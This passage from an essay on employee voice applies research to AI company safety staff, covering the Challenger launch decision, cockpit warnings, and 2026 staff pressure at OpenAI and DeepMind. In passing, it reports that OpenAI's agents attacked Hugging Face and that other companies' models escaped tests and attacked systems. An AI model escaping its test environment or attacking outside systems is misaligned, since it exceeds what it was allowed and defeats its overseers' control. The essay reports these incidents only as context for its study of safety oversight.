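By launch week, a request to cancel the release is likely to meet the most resistance, and a narrower request may have a better chance. If the danger lies in one feature, she could ask the company to leave it out or to release the model to a few hundred customers first. If the model itself is too dangerous to release, she should say so, because a smaller request would suggest that she thinks the rest is safe.

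After the launch, the company's options for fixing a problem depend on how it released the model. If customers use it through the company's own servers, the company can add filters or switch it off. If the company has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and the company cannot get the copies back. The deadline for raising concerns about publishing weights is therefore the release itself, even if the executive is not receptive before then.

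### Accidents as openings

An accident can draw leaders' attention to a concern they had ignored for years. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that such openings close quickly and benefit the advocates who already have a proposal ready. He studied governments, but research on companies and public agencies suggests something similar.

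*Failing to Learn?* (Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, 2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failure lost its value more slowly. Some lessons from an accident can therefore last, but attention to safety may not. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) found that drug companies shift back and forth between safety and innovation. A serious error turns a company's attention to safety, which then gradually drifts back to innovation.

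NASA's history fits this pattern. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the agency stopped shuttle flights for more than two and a half years and reorganised its safety work. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth. The investigation board concluded that schedule pressure and a weak safety programme, both present before Challenger, had returned. The decline had begun well before the second accident. The evidence that attention rises after a failure is much stronger than the evidence for how quickly it fades.

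The first response to an accident may also be too narrow. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after an automatic system repeatedly pushed its nose down. The American regulator ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions but let the aircraft keep flying. Regulators around the world grounded it only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. Someone who thought the design itself was at fault could have said so in those months, when people were already paying attention to the aircraft.

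People may learn more easily from others' accidents than from their own. Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino (2013) analysed ten years of heart operations by 71 surgeons who were using a new technique. Surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. One likely reason is that people explain away their own failures. An AI executive may find it easier to discuss a competitor's accident, because nobody is blaming the executive for it. A researcher can ask whether the same thing could happen at their company and suggest a test to find out.

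The best time to change a safety framework may be while the company is already rewriting it, as OpenAI was after its agents attacked another company in July 2026. A researcher with a draft clause ready can offer it while executives are looking for one. But a rewrite can also loosen a rule, as Anthropic's did with its evaluation deadline, so safety staff may have to defend existing rules as well as propose new ones.

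## Raising a concern together

A researcher who joined the company last month, or who finds a problem two weeks before a launch, cannot spend six years building credibility as EnviroTech did, but she can look for colleagues who already have it. Most voice researchers study one employee speaking to one manager, but a few have followed how colleagues handle each other's concerns. In 2026, staff at AI companies also tried several kinds of joint pressure, from a tense meeting to a union drive.

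### What allies add

Allies make a concern more credible. An executive may blame one tester's warning on her temperament, but that is harder when an engineer on another team has read the same logs and reached the same conclusion, especially if the engineer did so independently. Ten people who heard about the problem from the same tester add little evidence about the model, though they show the executive that ten people are worried.

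Allies also make it easier to speak. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after a roomful of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, they made only about a quarter as many errors. At work, where people's careers may be at stake, allies also offer some protection, because a manager can sideline one person more easily than six people whose work he needs.

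Finally, allies make a concern riskier for a leader to ignore. Ignoring forty employees may lead to resignations, stalled projects and awkward questions from the board, rather than just the loss of one employee's goodwill.

To raise a concern together, employees need to find out who agrees with them. Most of the people who told Milliken et al. that they had kept quiet about a problem also said that their coworkers knew about it. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A whole team may know that it stopped the biology tests at 60 tasks, while each member assumes the others don't mind. A researcher who asks two teammates whether they would raise the problem in the meeting finds out whether she has support, and perhaps whether she has misunderstood the tests.

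### Keeping a rejected idea alive

A refusal may not be final if colleagues go on working on the idea. For *The Voice Cultivation Process* (2021), Patricia Satterstrom, Michaela Kerrissey and Julia DiBenigno studied teamwork in health care, where people with very different amounts of power have to improve the same service. They followed about 200 ideas from lower-power members over more than two years. Some ideas that leaders had first rejected eventually went into practice, because other team members kept them alive in five ways:

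- Amplifying: repeating the idea later or to other people, and saying whose it was.
- Developing: asking questions that helped its author make it clearer.
- Legitimising: vouching for it, for instance by saying that it had worked elsewhere.
- Exemplifying: producing early evidence or a small demonstration.
- Issue-raising: pointing out its weaknesses so that the team could fix them.

A safety team could do the same after an executive refuses to extend a test. One colleague might run ten of the missing tasks in her spare time and show him the results. Another might admit that the full set takes too long and ask which tasks the team could combine.

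The researchers followed the ideas as they developed, so they did not have to rely on what successful sellers remembered. Still, colleagues may simply have chosen to support the better ideas. Cultivation also takes too long to help someone who wants to delay Monday's launch, but it may change the test schedule for the next model.

Kristin Bain, Tamar Kreps, Nathan Meikle and Elizabeth Tenney studied amplification in *Amplifying Voice in Organizations* (2021). They defined it as publicly endorsing someone else's contribution while giving that person credit. Women on Barack Obama's White House staff had agreed to do this for each other in meetings. In experiments, participants judged people in workplace discussions where a colleague either did or did not amplify the speaker's point. Amplification raised the status of both the speaker and the colleague. The researchers also tried the technique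 with staff at a nonprofit organisation.

The amplifier's gain in status matters because employees often fear that supporting an unpopular colleague will hurt them. But the researchers measured status, and a speaker can gain respect without getting the decision she wanted.

Who amplifies a concern also matters. Morrison's later review reports that supervisors give higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees do it more often. A junior tester may therefore gain more if a respected scientist repeats her point once than if she raises it a third time herself. If he says "As Priya found, we have run only 60 of the 100 tasks", the executive learns the fact and whom to ask about it.

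### What the study of lone employees leaves out

Scholars of industrial relations, who study unions, bargaining and workplace conflict, object to how this research defines voice. Michael Barry and Adrian Wilkinson asked in the title of a 2016 article whether voice, as organisational behaviour researchers define it, is "pro-social or pro-management". They argue that a definition limited to helpful suggestions leaves out employees who speak up for their own interests or against their employer's. Morrison reports a broader criticism that the field is narrow, individualistic and isolated from other research.

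The critics have in mind bodies such as unions and works councils. A works council is a committee that employees elect to deal with their employer. German law entitles it to be informed and consulted, and on some subjects the employer cannot act without its agreement. Objecting to a new shift system is part of a member's job, so she has less reason to worry that her boss will think her a complainer. Researchers who study only informal, individual voice miss this way of reducing the fear of speaking up.

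Morrison defends her definition but accepts that neglecting collective and formal mechanisms leaves a gap. That is reasonable, since researchers can study suggestions without also studying strikes, but the gap affects the practical advice. If researchers count a manager's approval as success, they will tend to recommend tact, credibility and good timing, and will learn little about employees who got their way because their employer had too much to lose by refusing. A company researcher who insists on a promised test may also be protecting the public in a way that hurts the company, and critics say the field overlooks this kind of voice.

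Collective bodies also have limits. They represent employees, whose interests can differ from the public's, as when a union defends jobs at a dangerous plant. German works councils have their strongest rights over matters such as working hours and staff monitoring, and much less say over whether a product is safe to sell.

### The dispute over the OpenAI president's donations

The clearest case of staff pressure in 2026 concerned Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched as a $100 million effort to support AI-friendly politicians, backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Gizmodo, Brockman and his wife each gave it $12.5 million in 2025.

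By spring 2026, some OpenAI employees were raising concerns about Leading the Future with the company's global affairs team. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify how OpenAI was connected to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. They were also disappointed that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

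On 1 June, OpenAI published a statement that Brockman's donations were personal and that it did not direct the group and could not see into its operations. Several researchers welcomed the statement, and one noted that staff could now show it to congressional aides. Within weeks, OpenAI had also dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315.

The statement did not settle the matter. Transformer reported that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC, and that the director of an affiliated group had named OpenAI as one of his four funders. OpenAI and the super PAC denied that the company had funded it. Meanwhile, some employees gave their own money to the other side. The Center for Political Accountability (2026) reports that three OpenAI researchers gave $5,000 each to Guardrails, a rival super PAC, and that people listing OpenAI as their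 employer gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates. By comparison, Leading the Future had raised nearly $76 million.

At the end of September, news broke that Brockman had told staff he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He had promised $50 million and paid half. Lovely's (2026) *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* drew on internal Slack messages. According to an Arabic summary, Emarat Al Youm's *رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط الموظفين*, employees warned that the donations were hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented staff to competitors such as Anthropic, which takes a stricter line on safety. The employees may well have thought the donations wrong, but both reported arguments were about harm to the company, so an executive indifferent to their politics could still accept them.

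Lovely's headline credits the employees, and Brockman's message to staff partly supports that. He wrote that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction "for people here", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site that quotes the message from the New York Times. Because he was writing to staff, though, he might have given them more credit than they deserve.

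Other pressures may have contributed. Greg Casar, the Democratic congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that progressives had worked to make the super PAC toxic and that "the pressure is working". The group had also embarrassed its donors in June, when its affiliate admitted that an outside vendor had run fake accounts on X. By then, OpenAI's positions on state laws were moving away from those of Andreessen Horowitz, so Brockman may have seen less reason to fund a joint venture. With elections weeks away, the group had also raised so much that it may not have needed his second $25 million.

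Staff pressure was probably one of several causes, and it may have worked partly by bringing the outside criticism into the company. The request was also fairly easy to grant, because Brockman saved $25 million by agreeing, whereas a chief executive who delays a launch loses money.

### The July letter

While that dispute continued, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of AI development. It appeared in late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in ABC7, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

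Senior leaders were among the signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's founders, and vice-presidents at Meta and Google. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a signatory too. OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment. Because the request was addressed to the government, a company could support it without changing its own plans.

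The letter's main effect may have been on its signatories. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later started another AI company, wrote beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An engineer who had thought herself unusually worried could now see a thousand names, some of them far senior to her, and could mention the letter in a meeting without seeming extreme. It would help her less if she wanted to object to a skipped test, because the signatories didn't ask any company to keep a particular promise.

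### Coxon's resignation and the Coalition

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons, writing that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His resignation seems to have led others to speak out more, although Hirschman worried that exit weakens voice.

According to The Irish Times, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who remained at Anthropic, wrote that day that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman quickly agreed.

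It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Researchers at three companies had been meeting since the July hack to discuss what to do, and Amodei may have been working on a 3,800-word essay for some time. Coxon's resignation probably gave people who were already worried an occasion to say so. A later resignation might attract less attention, and a quiet one would attract almost none. Anthropic also lost an employee who could have objected at its meetings.

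Two days after Coxon's announcement, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin presented an alternative to leaving. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff had begun as a side project to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin asked those who remained in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage. The Coalition's stated aim comes closest among the 2026 efforts to enforcing a safety framework, but there is no public case yet of a company meeting an obligation because the Coalition pressed it to.

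### The proposal to unionise

Group support did not protect everyone. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, saying it had found a pattern of misconduct that included breaking its rules for handling sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the July hack. One, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, and said OpenAI had told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the hack, and it did not publish details.

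The three answered with a joint letter saying that such abrupt dismissals made current staff afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, employees who cannot tell why a colleague lost her job may decide it is safest to say less.

That autumn, the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed the firings in an argument for organising AI workers. American labour law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions, even without a recognised union. The blog points out that some safety demands, such as whistleblower protection or staffing for safety teams, also concern working conditions. Employees who strike over a danger unrelated to their workplace lose the law's protection, but the blog argues that companies would still be reluctant to fire dozens of scarce researchers.

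An organisation of this kind could also make a company's promises more believable, because it could investigate and object if the company broke one. The blog also suggests that organised staff at two companies might agree that neither group would work on a model design that is hard to monitor. That would weaken executives' argument that they cannot slow down because a competitor would overtake them. If the companies made such a deal themselves, they might break antitrust law.

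This is an advocate's case, and parts of it are untested. The blog acknowledges that the deal between staff groups may be on the border of legality. American labour law also excludes supervisors, so a senior researcher who manages a team may have less protection than the people she manages. Enforcing a legal right can also take years, which would not help an employee who loses access to the model's test results the day she loses her job.

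The most advanced attempt was in London, where Google DeepMind staff objected to military contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles disputes over union recognition, to trigger a ballot. A union official said management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

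By 1 December, about 1,200 employees were preparing to vote. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account based partly on anonymous interviews, reports that organisers wanted a right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds. Management argued that staff could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. This disagreement matters for safety staff elsewhere because a union that wins recognition may still have no right to bargain over a launch.

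### When joint pressure hardens leaders

Google had faced this kind of pressure before, with varying results. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. In 2024, employees held sit-ins at its offices over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Google fired about 50 people. It dropped the weapons pledge the following year.

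The two protests differed in contract size, the number of people involved, the mood of the company and other ways, so they cannot show that letters work and sit-ins don't. But they fit an older theory from Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton, who argued in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981) that organisations under threat tend to take in less information, centralise control and fall back on familiar responses. An executive who sees a protest as a challenge to his authority may start thinking about discipline instead of the contract.

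Joint pressure seems most promising when the leader can agree without losing control or admitting misconduct. At OpenAI, employees went to the responsible executive first and initially asked for clarification. Brockman could later describe his decision as ending a distraction. Pressure is more likely to make leaders resist when the demand threatens a large source of revenue, or when the method, such as a leak or an office occupation, gives them a separate reason to punish people.

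To raise the 40 unfinished biology tasks, three people who know about the tests, including one the executive trusts, could see him privately and each say what they have checked. An open letter would be a poor response, because he would have to defend himself in public and most of the signatories would know nothing about the tests. If he refuses to act, the three can tell him they intend to take the matter to the next person with authority over the release. They should agree beforehand on what they will accept, since he may offer one of them a compromise that the others think unsafe.

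### Whose skills give them leverage

The force of a threat to leave depends on how badly the company needs the person. 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report, describes researchers with pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars who have helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their staff will conclude that they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep people. Steinhorn's interviewees said DeepMind worried so much about losing staff that it had made no layoffs in years.

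OpenAI's employees showed how strong this leverage can be in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. The New Republic's *The (Open)AI Apocalypse is Here* reported that 505 of them, more than 70% of the staff, threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The threat was credible because they could all move to the same employer, and Altman was back within days. But employees with scarce skills can use their power for or against oversight. In this case they used it against the board, which was responsible for overseeing Altman and had said he was "not consistently candid" with it. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale.

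Safety researchers may have less of this power than their salaries suggest. A model is delayed if the people who train it stop work, but if the people who test it stop, the company may be tempted to launch without the tests, which is the outcome the testers were trying to prevent. A safety team that wants to be able to refuse work therefore needs allies among the engineers who build the model. Scarce skills don't guarantee a job either, since two of the three people OpenAI fired in October were researchers.

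Others have little individual leverage. Programme managers, junior testers and contractors are easier to replace, and an employee whose visa depends on her job risks more by losing it. About 14,000 security officers at the California offices of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike in September, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). Their dispute is with the staffing agencies that employ them, not the AI companies. Unlike a star researcher, who can threaten to leave on her own, the officers rely on their numbers and their union.

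The researchers' bargaining power may not last. Astral Codex Ten urges them to act soon because AI could start to make them obsolete within a year, and DeepMind employees gave Steinhorn a similar reason for organising now. That forecast may be wrong, but a right to object that staff win now could outlast their bargaining power if the company puts it in writing and someone else can enforce it.

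## Why leaders act on some warnings and dismiss others

An executive who hears a warning judges both the problem and the person describing it, and his opinion of the person can affect his opinion of the problem. If he decides that a tester is disloyal or excitable, he may never look closely at her results. Employees try to guess these reactions before they speak. Researchers have studied them by asking managers to rate people who object and by reading transcripts of warnings that pilots gave minutes before a crash.

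### How managers rate people who object

In 2012 Burris, who had earlier studied managers' openness with Detert, compared employees who challenge the way an organisation works with employees who defend it. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies:

- In a field study of 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, people who defended existing practices got better ratings, and supervisors more often rated challengers as poor performers.
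- In an experiment, 45 business students and working professionals played the manager and read what an employee had said. They thought challengers less loyal, more threatening and worse at their jobs, and were less willing to adopt their ideas.
- In a second experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a small bookstore chain. Challengers again tended to get lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

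The field study alone could not show that managers penalise people for objecting, because the challengers might really have been weaker at their jobs. The first experiment avoids this problem because its participants knew only what they had read. It was small, and nobody's budget or career was at stake, but the results of all three studies were consistent. Burris found that doubts about loyalty and feelings of threat both helped to explain the penalty, though in different ways.

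A researcher who asks her company to follow its safety framework is both challenging what the launch team is doing and defending the company's published policy. If managers react badly to challengers partly because challengers seem disloyal, it may help her to present herself as a defender of rules the executives approved. Nobody seems to have tested this, and an executive who sees the framework as an obstacle may still consider her disloyal.

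Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017) combined the results of many studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* and found that employees who spoke up more also performed moderately better at work. The link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how well people did their core tasks and how much they helped beyond them, so good workers may just be more likely to speak up. Promotive voice was associated with better job performance, and prohibitive voice with worse.

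This helps to explain why speaking up can look harmless on average and still hurt safety staff. The average includes many helpful suggestions, while most safety concerns are prohibitive. However, a correlation cannot show whether objecting lowers a person's performance rating. Employees who are struggling may find more to object to, and supervisors often supply the ratings in these studies, so the ratings may partly reflect their annoyance.

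Coworkers can also penalize the person who raised a concern. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of what follows when employees speak up, describes a manager who feels threatened and rejects a suggestion, which lowers the speaker's status among coworkers who saw it happen. A safety team could lose the cooperation of engineers who saw its warning rejected, even if they had no view on the dispute.

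### Why some managers take objections badly

In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Burris and Caroline Bartel studied how managers' self-doubt affects their openness to employees' input. They first surveyed managers and their staff at a multinational oil and gas company. Managers who doubted they could meet the expectations of their role asked for less input, and their staff spoke up less. The researchers then ran an experiment that varied how capable participants felt as managers. Those who felt less capable were more averse to employees' input because they wanted to protect their egos.

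In a company that promotes brilliant engineers quickly, a new vice-president who privately doubts that he understands biological risk may be the least inclined to ask the biology team questions, even though he has the most to learn from it. If a researcher meets him alone and explains the test before she criticises the schedule, he has a chance to catch up without others watching.

Managers can also be too confident to listen. In four experiments published in 2012, Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick found that people who felt powerful gave less weight to advice. Participants with little power paid more attention to experts than to novices, whereas powerful ones discounted both about equally. Powerful participants gave expert advice more weight when the researchers led them to feel that they were cooperating with their advisers. A very confident executive may therefore hear a specialist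 but give her opinion no more weight than anyone else's, whereas an insecure one may avoid hearing her.

In *Keeping It Between Us* (2021), Isaakyan, Sherf and colleagues found that managers were less willing to endorse suggestions made in front of others than those made in private, because public suggestions threatened their image. This partly supports the advice never to embarrass the boss in public, but a private conversation has no witnesses if the manager later forgets it.

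Isaakyan and colleagues found that a good relationship with the speaker reduced this problem, but other research suggests that it does not help with every kind of message. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships*, Hurst and fellow researchers expected leaders to be more receptive to challenging messages from employees with whom they had strong relationships, but found that they were not. Employees who felt close to their leaders were also no more likely to voice such concerns. A good relationship may spare a manager embarrassment without making the manager more willing to agree that something is wrong. Safety staff should still build trust with product teams, but they should not expect trust alone to persuade them.

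These studies also measure success loosely. Nieberle and Fladerer criticize researchers for using "endorsement" to describe many different reactions by managers. A manager who says "good point" and one who reschedules the launch could both count as endorsing a concern, though only the second has reduced the danger.

### What crews said before air accidents

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, studied how people respond to warnings when the danger is real, which questionnaires cannot show. They used transcripts of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, taken mainly from cockpit voice recorders. The accidents killed 11,001 people, which the researchers estimate was roughly 15% of all deaths in commercial and corporate aviation over that period. The researchers analysed 14,128 turns of conversation among captains, first officers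 and flight engineers. Assistants marked each turn in which someone raised a danger, then classified how others reacted within the next three turns.

Crew members had raised a danger in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed in flight. In the average transcript, warnings and expressions of concern made up about 14% of what the crew said. These findings contradict the common assumption that such accidents happen because a frightened junior officer says nothing.

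The researchers scored each response from −1 to 2, with −1 for disagreement, 0 for no response, 1 for agreement in words and 2 for immediate action. The average was 0.89, close to agreement in words. In 82 accidents, every classifiable response was favourable. In another 33 accidents, colleagues responded badly at least twice, and in one of these they did so 33 times. Crews listened to junior officers less than to captains.

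| Flight | The warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| TWA 514 | The first officer complained repeatedly that the altimeter reading was jumping around | The captain was trying to see the ground and did not respond |
| Kalitta 808 | The flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed | The others were looking for a strobe light to guide the landing |
| Surinam 764 | The first officer said the aircraft looked too high for the runway | The captain answered that it was now all right |
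| Aeroflot 9981 | The co-pilot asked to abandon the landing | The captain first asked why, then agreed too late |
| USAF 27 | The co-pilot pointed out a lot of birds | The captain agreed, but the crew did not react in time |
| SAS 751 | The first officer reported engine trouble and asked to turn back | The crew understood the problem but could not fix it, because the engines had taken in ice |

Only the first three are plain failures to listen. In the others, someone understood the warning too late or could not act on it, which is why Noort and colleagues conclude that speaking up is not enough to prevent harm. They want researchers and trainers to focus more on making warnings effective, particularly by improving how people respond to them.

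The first part of that conclusion is sound, since crews spoke up and crashed anyway. But Noort and colleagues had no transcripts from normal flights or near misses, which airlines guard closely. If a first officer's warning made the captain pull up in time, that conversation is not in the data. The study therefore cannot show how often warnings work, and the 82 accidents with favourable responses do not show that listening is useless. The researchers also checked agreement between their coders on only two transcripts.

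In accidents where crews listened badly, both the crew as a whole and its junior officers spoke up less. The link was weak, explaining about 4% of the variation in speaking up between transcripts. Noort and colleagues interpret it as people giving up after a poor response, but averages for a whole transcript don't show whether the bad listening came first.

Airlines have since the early 1980s trained crews to share information and question each other, in programmes known as crew resource management. After this training began, crews in the transcripts listened better but raised fewer concerns. Noort and colleagues suggest that people who get an answer have less need to repeat themselves. The training may also have prevented some accidents, and those flights would be missing from the data. The changes appeared only among airlines from countries with low "power distance", where people are less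 inclined to accept inequality between superiors and subordinates as natural.

Junior officers also spoke up less at airlines from countries with high power distance, but captains there were no worse at listening. In a study of 33 countries that Morrison reviews, power distance was associated with silence out of resignation or consideration for others but not with silence out of fear, which researchers sometimes use to explain such reticence.

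The captain of TWA 514 did not answer a warning because he was concentrating on something else. Indifference to safety cannot explain it, since a captain who ignores a warning will probably die with everyone else. An AI executive in launch week may also miss a warning because he is thinking about prices, customers and a press announcement. Employees who assume that the executive does not care may give up too early. He has days to respond instead of seconds, so a researcher has time to repeat the warning, and he has less excuse than the captain for not responding.

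### What better listening involves

Researchers have begun to study responses to warnings as a subject of their own, called safety listening. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in organizations*, define it as the response to any voice that calls for action to prevent harm. They found 36 terms and definitions for it in earlier research, which makes results hard to compare.

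In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, a companion study of aviation, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) found that when crew members engage with a warning, the team can build a shared, accurate picture of a developing danger, which may prevent an accident. They recommend judging people by what they do when someone raises a concern rather than by their attitudes towards listening. A captain may believe he welcomes questions and still dismiss one with "Now it's okay."

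The same group has developed EARS, a tool for classifying responses to safety concerns in real conversations. Its categories include escalating and amplifying a concern. According to LSE, where the researchers work, organisations can use it to analyse incidents and to compare how people listen before and after training, and can adapt it outside aviation.

An AI company could do a similar review of its own records. Someone outside the product team could take the last 30 safety concerns that staff raised in writing and note whether the recipient asked a question, passed the concern on, changed something, explained a refusal or did not reply. This would show executives how they respond in practice, though not which concerns were correct. Researchers have not yet shown that companies that improve on such a measure have fewer accidents.

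### The night before the Challenger launch

A well-documented case of a dismissed warning is the teleconference on the evening of 27 January 1986, about 15 hours before the space shuttle Challenger took off. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, spoke with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The forecast for the launch site was below freezing.

The engineers worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints between sections of each booster. Hot gas had leaked past them on several earlier flights, most seriously on the coldest launch so far, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C). Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to close a gap. Thiokol recommended not launching until the seals reached at least 53°F, which ruled out a launch the next morning.

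NASA's managers objected to Thiokol's recommendation not to launch in the cold. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so the data did not show that cold was to blame. He asked when Thiokol wanted him to launch, "next April?" George Hardy, another manager, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, could not say exactly how much more dangerous the cold would be, only that conditions were moving "away from goodness".

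Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw it was having no effect. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Robert Lund, the head of engineering, had presented the recommendation against launching. Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without the engineers to recommend launching, and one of them signed the recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, had refused to sign it. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after take-off, and all seven people on board died.

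Boisjoly later told the presidential commission that investigated the accident that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. He said this was the reverse of a normal review, in which a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund gave similar testimony. With the burden of proof reversed, uncertain data about the cold became a reason to launch instead of a reason to wait.

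The engineers' case also had a weakness. They had compared temperatures only among flights with seal damage, and the cold did not stand out. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found a clear pattern. All four flights with seals below 65°F had shown damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer flights. Mulloy was therefore questioning a poor argument for a correct conclusion. If he had asked what else the engineers needed to settle the matter, the missing comparison might have come up, since the records already existed.

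In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept damage to the seals as normal over several years, because each flight with damaged seals had returned safely. She disputed the popular view that reckless managers had knowingly overruled the experts. Managers routinely demanded numbers from contractors, and they broke no rule they recognised on the night before the launch. If she is right, better people in the same positions might have made the same decision. The burden of proof then matters more, because even conscientious managers will launch if the rules require it whenever nobody can prove the danger.

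The commission also found that the NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that Thiokol had at first advised against it. The managers they relied on had heard the objection but considered it resolved and did not pass it on.

An executive can reverse the burden of proof without meaning to. If he asks the researcher who has finished 60 of the 100 biology tasks what dangers she has found so far, and she says "nothing definite", he may feel entitled to launch. She can answer that the framework requires the company to check whether the model is dangerous before release, and that this check is unfinished while 40 tasks remain. She should also ask who else has to approve the launch and whether they know the test is incomplete.

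### The warnings that OpenAI's executives turned down

The closest equivalent at an AI company became public in a New York Times article at the end of September 2026. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months before July, when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The employees were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that testing had to go as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the version reprinted in DT Next, the employees said the company added no security measures.

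The employees raised a question about safety, but the answer they got was about the schedule. As reported, they were not asking OpenAI to cancel anything. Better monitoring might have caused a delay of a few days, or only taken up some engineers' time, and nothing in the reported answer suggests that anyone worked out which.

Two OpenAI employees said other workers had raised similar concerns for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said executives dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, replied that OpenAI was committed to safety, took any concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development.

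The reporters saw the messages, so there is little doubt that the employees warned the executives and that the executives answered as described. But the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on people who spoke anonymously because OpenAI had not authorised them to talk. They had good reason to hide their names, though readers cannot judge how much of the decision they saw. The article also paraphrases the e-mails, so it is hard to tell whether the employees described a particular weakness, which an executive can do far more about, or a general unease. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, a conflict of interest that it disclosed.

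As with other scandals, this story doesn't include the warnings that executives heeded or that proved false. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models also escaped from tests and attacked other systems. Better monitoring at OpenAI might have caught its agents early, but nobody has shown that it would have stopped them.

In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. Employees often believe that proof makes it safe to speak, but the researchers had brought proof and Stuckey's first reaction was to criticise how they had got it.

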